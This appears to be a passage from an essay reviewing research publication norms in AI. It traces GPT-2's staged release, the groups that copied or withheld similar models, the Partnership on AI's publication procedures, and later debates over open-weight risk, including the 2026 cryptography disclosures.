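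This refutes the claim that publishing a model must be good because publishing knowledge is good. It does not show that the knowledge is worthless, and Shevlane does not say it is. A doctoral student at Berkeley told him that open release is how the field finds out what a model can do. The only problem, the student added with a laugh, is that it is too late once everyone has found out that a model can be misused.

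### Leaving it to users and governments

In September 2019 the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a language model slightly larger than GPT-2. Users could choose the kind of text it produced, including posts in the style of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Salesforce's researchers, who had consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, argued that release would let others reproduce their work and give defenders the tools they needed, and that scientists cannot govern misuse by restraining themselves. Richard Socher, the company's chief scientist, made the argument about defenders in a blog post, where he compared the matter to information security.

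Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) developed that last argument in a separate paper, *Pretrained AI Models*. They begin with the public rankings on which labs compete for the best score, and argue that people chasing a shared target cannot be expected to step back and judge whether they should continue. They add that a lab does not decide what its model is used for, because a user can keep most of a trained network as it is and retrain only the last few layers on new material, which takes far less computing. Within a year of BERT's release, others had adapted it for medicine, patents and storytelling. They compare this to American farmers who used the Ford Model T to run washing machines and saw wood. Their examples of harmful adaptations include DeepNude, an app that used a published image model to produce fake nude pictures of women.

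Varshney and colleagues therefore want model-makers and users to share responsibility, with codes of conduct and continued monitoring after release, of the kind regulators do for medicines. Many of Shevlane's interviewees went further and left governments to deal with misuse. One called it "a policy problem" that researchers could do nothing about. Another, a professor who also worked for a large technology company, said that even a pen can be used to stab someone in the eye, and that society decides whether a technology does harm.

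Shevlane thinks this view is convenient for researchers, because if society settles everything, nothing they do matters. He also finds the Salesforce argument circular, because researchers say that researchers cannot restrain themselves and then treat this as a reason to release the model. Varshney and colleagues also do not explain in detail how anyone would govern the users.

In his best reply, Shevlane draws the opposite conclusion from the Salesforce team's own figures. The team estimated that GPT-2 cost $250,000 to train, while adapting BERT to a standard question-answering task cost $3. They took this to show how easily a model's maker can lose control of it. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin started from a similar cost gap and argued that because few can afford to train such a model, the lab that does so has unusual power over how people use it. The lab gives up that power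 when it uploads the weights. The two costs are for different models, and Shevlane estimates that copying GPT-2 would have cost only $25,000 to $50,000. Even so, training would cost thousands of times more than adapting.

The comparison with medicines also helps Shevlane more than it helps Salesforce, because a regulator can order a bad drug off the shelves but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Varshney and colleagues are right that a lab cannot foresee every use, but that gives the lab a reason to keep some way of responding later. Keeping it is worthwhile only while few others can build the same model, and someone still has to decide how the lab should use it. Governments are an obvious candidate, though *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is Best Left to Researchers*, a commentary on the GPT-2 affair, argued that they move too slowly and that researchers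 would have to make such decisions themselves.

### The later dispute over added risk

By 2023 much more capable models were available for download, and the debate had turned to which models, if any, developers should withhold. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that open release has usually done more good than harm in software and AI. But they expect that some future models could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and argue that developers should not release those openly, at least at first. They suggest other ways to get some of the same benefits, including controlled access for researchers.

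In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call for better evidence of how much danger open models add beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other existing tools. For instance, a model's explanation of how to obtain a dangerous virus is weak evidence of added risk until someone checks what a web search would have found. They say an assessment should also consider existing defences and how easily people could adapt them. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models add.

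This is close to the question about counterfactual possession that Shevlane and Dafoe asked in 2020. The 2023 and 2024 papers differ mainly over what to do while the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues are wary of restricting models because of untested fears, while Seger and colleagues worry more about a release that nobody can undo.

In 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the risks directly before publishing gpt-oss, its first openly downloadable language model since GPT-2. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a capable attacker might, training the model further to make it as good as they could at dangerous biology and hacking. The resulting version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. It might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models, but it was not much more capable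 than those models. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

That is far better evidence than anyone had about GPT-2 in February 2019. But it compares the new model partly with open models that other developers had already released, and each release raises the baseline for the next. Shevlane and Dafoe had objected to this reasoning by small steps in 2020. To meet their objection, a developer would also have to compare its model with what people could do before any of the recent open models came out.

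## Whether a research field can hold a result back

A lab that withholds a model gains only the time until another group publishes an equivalent. In February 2019 many critics expected that time to be too short to matter. An assistant professor at New York University was confident that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. Shevlane treats the rest of that year as a test, and in his thesis he traces what other groups did with the similar models they built.

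### A student who changed his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would put it online unless somebody changed his mind. The work had taken him about 200 hours, and he had never used a model of this type. He estimated that OpenAI's published code was about 80 per cent of what he needed. Google had supplied the computing free, and he valued it at about $43,000. OpenAI's secrecy was part of what attracted him, and he told Shevlane that "it was much cooler to do something scary". He also thought the lab was hoarding information out of greed.

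Leahy emailed OpenAI when he posted the announcement, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of GPT-2's authors. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, drawing on Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried, but still inclined to release the model.

Then Leahy spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make very capable AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm, but that it mattered more for researchers to get used to caution before anyone built something dangerous. Leahy agreed completely and kept the model back. He did not want to be remembered as the first person to break a norm of caution, and he summed up the existing norm as "publish everything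 or we will make fun of you".

Leahy's copy turned out to be far weaker than the original, so withholding it prevented little harm. The episode is better evidence of how a researcher can be persuaded to withhold a model. Details about misuse swayed Leahy a little, and an argument about the field's habits fully convinced him. But he had publicly asked people to argue with him, and a lab cannot count on every capable student to do that.

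### The copies and the companies behind them

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two Brown University students, published their copy in August without speaking to OpenAI's policy staff. They had asked some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice but got no reply. Their model was the first that anyone could easily download that roughly matched the quality of the largest GPT-2. On standard tests it generally scored a little below the largest GPT-2 and above OpenAI's second-largest version.

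In their blog post, whose title included the words "You Can Too", they at first valued the computing at $500,000. Google had again supplied it free. After a reader asked whether the title meant anyone with $500,000 to spare, they removed the figure as misleading, since they had trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000 by letting a single run last more than a month.

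Salesforce released CTRL in September, but other groups held back:

| 2019 | Group | Largest model (parameters) | What the group did with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Washington (Grover) | 1.5 billion | Gave them to researchers who asked, then to everyone in September |
| June | Leahy | 1.5 billion | Withheld them |
| June | Facebook and Harvard | 1.4 billion | Withheld them |
| August | NVIDIA (Megatron) | 8.3 billion | Withheld them but published the training code |
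| August | Gokaslan and Cohen | 1.5 billion | Published them |
| September | Salesforce (CTRL) | 1.6 billion | Published them |

Google's cloud service helped all four groups that copied or closely imitated GPT-2: Leahy, the Brown students, the Washington team and Salesforce. Programmers have to tailor a large model's code to one kind of chip, so anyone building on these models would find it easiest to keep renting Google's. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for the company's chips. He also said Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly, because it did not want news stories about the company handing out dangerous computing power.

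NVIDIA sells the rival chips, and its Megatron code made it easy to train such models on them. Gokaslan thought a high school student with enough money could now train one. NVIDIA could serve its customers with the code alone, and according to Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, it withheld the weights to avoid bad press.

Some companies openly followed OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open-source AI, said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. One of its employees told Shevlane that releasing one sooner would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed heavily from OpenAI's work. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news but followed its lead out of respect. In early 2020, Google withheld a chatbot and Microsoft withheld a model with 17 billion parameters. Cameron credited OpenAI's warnings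 for Microsoft's decision, but Shevlane could not interview the researchers who built these models.

### A partial success

Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. The range fits the dates in the table. The Washington team began handing out its largest model nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement. The Brown copy appeared after six months and CTRL after seven.

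Shevlane calls this a partial success. The critics were right that students could copy the model, but the first good public copy took much longer than a month or two. But he measured the delay, not its benefits, and a delay of a few months helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

OpenAI also shortened the delay by refusing researchers access to GPT-2. Three groups published a comparable model, and two of them, the Brown students and the Washington team, had first wanted to study GPT-2 itself. If OpenAI had given them access, they might not have published their own models. The Brown students might have gone ahead anyway, because they also wanted an open model that others could compare later ones against.

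Shevlane attributes much of the rest to how the field is organised. ICML, a large AI conference, accepted more than 1,000 papers in 2020 from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half came entirely from universities. Companies review papers before publication and employ lawyers and press officers who worry about scandal, but a university department has little power to stop a professor from publishing.

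The number of capable groups matters a great deal. As an illustration, suppose that each group able to copy a model has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, whatever the others do. The chance that all *n* groups hold back is

0.9ⁿ

which is 73 per cent for three groups, 35 per cent for ten and about half of one per cent for fifty. A lab can hope to persuade three groups, but with fifty it needs some other obstacle, such as cost.

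### A rule for the whole field

This is a problem for the rule Shevlane and Dafoe proposed in 2020, that researchers should decide whether to publish as if they were deciding for the whole field, ignoring what others are about to publish. In his thesis, Shevlane shows that others do publish, and he judges staged release by how long it delays them. A lab that followed only the 2020 rule could deny its model to honest researchers and gain a delay of just a few weeks.

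The rule still has much in its favour. People who predict that others will publish are often predicting the behaviour of people who reason as they do. A doctoral student in Canada told Shevlane that everything they worked on was likely to be "pretty harmful", but that someone else would do it if they did not. If enough researchers think this way, they make the prediction true.

The copies also depended on what OpenAI had published. Leahy started from its code, and the other groups had its paper, so their success does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had published nothing. Shlegeris persuaded Leahy with an argument about what the whole field should do, after warnings about GPT-2 itself had failed to convince him.

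The rule is a good way to decide which custom to support, but a lab cannot use it to estimate how long a delay will last. The lab needs that estimate too, because much of the harm from withholding falls on other people. Cameron admitted that the copies already online had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the largest model.

### The Partnership on AI's procedures

Somebody has to organise persuasion that must reach hundreds of groups. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and many other non-profits, took this on soon after the GPT-2 announcement. In March 2019 it and OpenAI held a dinner for researchers and corporate managers. According to Shevlane, the guests discussed whether company labs should check papers for malicious uses before publication, and did not agree. But one guest, who had recently designed a major lab's review process, left keen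 to explore adding such a check.

The Partnership on AI preferred to improve how researchers make publication decisions rather than rule on particular papers. On its web page about publication norms, it argues that separate decisions can undermine one another. For example, one lab may delay a release to work on safeguards while a competitor uses the time to launch a similar system. A company may also present the protection of its trade secrets as social responsibility. To protect authors who wait, the Partnership suggests they publish a cryptographic hash of their paper, a short code that reveals nothing of the contents but lets them prove later that they had already written it.

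The page also lists questions for authors. They should imagine regretting publication a year later, and also regretting not publishing, and say why in each case. They should consider who might misuse the work and what resources those people have. They should also ask how soon another group would make the same discovery, the consideration that Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to set aside.

Salesforce used these questions before it released CTRL. In their paper, its researchers wrote that experts at the Partnership had reviewed the release and had drawn on "a broad set of values from across society". But Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had supplied the questions without consulting its partner organisations or recommending release. Salesforce answered the questions privately, sent back a summary of its conclusions, and told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The Partnership's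 staff had to sign non-disclosure agreements. One of them had worried that the draft paper did not make clear who had taken part, and the Partnership asked Salesforce to correct this. Shevlane calls the process "private, structured self-reflection". The questions may have helped Salesforce to think, but it cannot use its answers to show that society had a say while it keeps them secret.

In May 2021 the Partnership published its advice, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), with six recommendations:

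1. Authors should report what their work adds and why they did it, what consequences it might have, and how much computing it took.
2. Researchers should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of their work.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a project is still an idea.
4. Leaders should commend researchers who identify harmful consequences.
5. Conferences and journals should have reviewers judge how well authors have considered the consequences.
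6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate review, by experts from several fields, for papers that may be too risky to publish in full.

The Partnership sensibly separates judging an author's candour from judging the danger of the work. If an honest account of the risks could get a paper rejected, authors would leave out the worst risks. The request to report how much computing the work used is also practical, because the figure gives an idea of how many groups could copy it.

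But these procedures would not have stopped the Brown students, who published in a blog post and needed no reviewer's approval. The Partnership on AI also leaves open how much risk is too much. It concedes that the field has not agreed on what counts as risky research, and suggests that someone might develop risk levels like those for biology laboratories. It warns that reviewers may believe they have caught every danger when they have missed a serious one.

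There is little sign that anyone adopted the recommendations as a set. The Partnership on AI names no adopter on its project page. NeurIPS does much of what the Partnership asks of conferences, but it introduced impact statements in 2020 and a checklist for authors in March 2021, before the recommendations came out. In an undated job advertisement, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, the Partnership sought someone to study the difficulties of adopting responsible publication practices. In 2023 it turned to guidance for companies that deploy large models, which it had listed in 2021 as future work.

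### How long a lead lasts now

High costs held back copies of GPT-3 for much longer than persuasion had held back copies of GPT-2. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and published it in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and took more than 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Leahy, who by then wanted safety researchers to have an open version, set out to copy it with EleutherAI. He told Shevlane that GPT-2 could generally fit on one chip, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines. Google could not spare enough computing. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company, offered its own, but a worldwide chip shortage then held up its orders. In February 2022, 21 months after the paper, EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

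Leads of that length had disappeared by 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla, which advocates open models, put the lag at about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's October 2026 comparison for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

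Shevlane counted the time until people could download a copy of one particular model, whereas the 2026 estimates count the time until an open model performs as well, however it was developed. The estimates also leave out any period in which a lab keeps a model to itself, so a lab's real lead may be longer.

A six-month delay can be enough if defenders work quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview first to selected organisations, including makers of widely used software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. This approach suits software because programmers can patch it quickly, but it is less useful against dangers that take years to fix.

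### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic later used the same model to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

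The companies treated their next findings differently. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

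The questions Shevlane and Dafoe asked in 2020 have a fairly clear answer in this case. The US standards agency NIST has already issued a fix, its "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say these standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Defenders can switch to them without knowing how the attacks work, so a warning gives defenders most of what they need, while the methods would mainly help attackers. Defenders were worse off with GPT-2, because nobody had a replacement for people's trust in what they read.

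But the fix will spread slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to finish moving their own systems, and now aim for the first half of 2027. Both are rich and know exactly what the danger is. Hospitals, banks and the owners of old equipment will probably take longer, like the building owners who had to change every lock by hand. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, the new standards will come too late for messages already intercepted and stored.

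Other groups may well find the weaknesses too. Two labs separately found weaknesses within months, although they have not said whether these were the same ones, and they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". If open models stay three to seven months behind, outsiders could have similar tools about when the two companies finish their own move. The wait may be some months longer because the companies' models were unreleased, but the discoveries date from before December, which shortens it.

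Secrecy does some harm even in this case. Defenders cannot tell which systems to replace first if they don't know which algorithm is affected, and official statements have not helped them much. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two American notices from 2 December. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, but said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that it saw no immediate and widespread threat. Independent cryptographers cannot determine how serious the threat is until they see the work.
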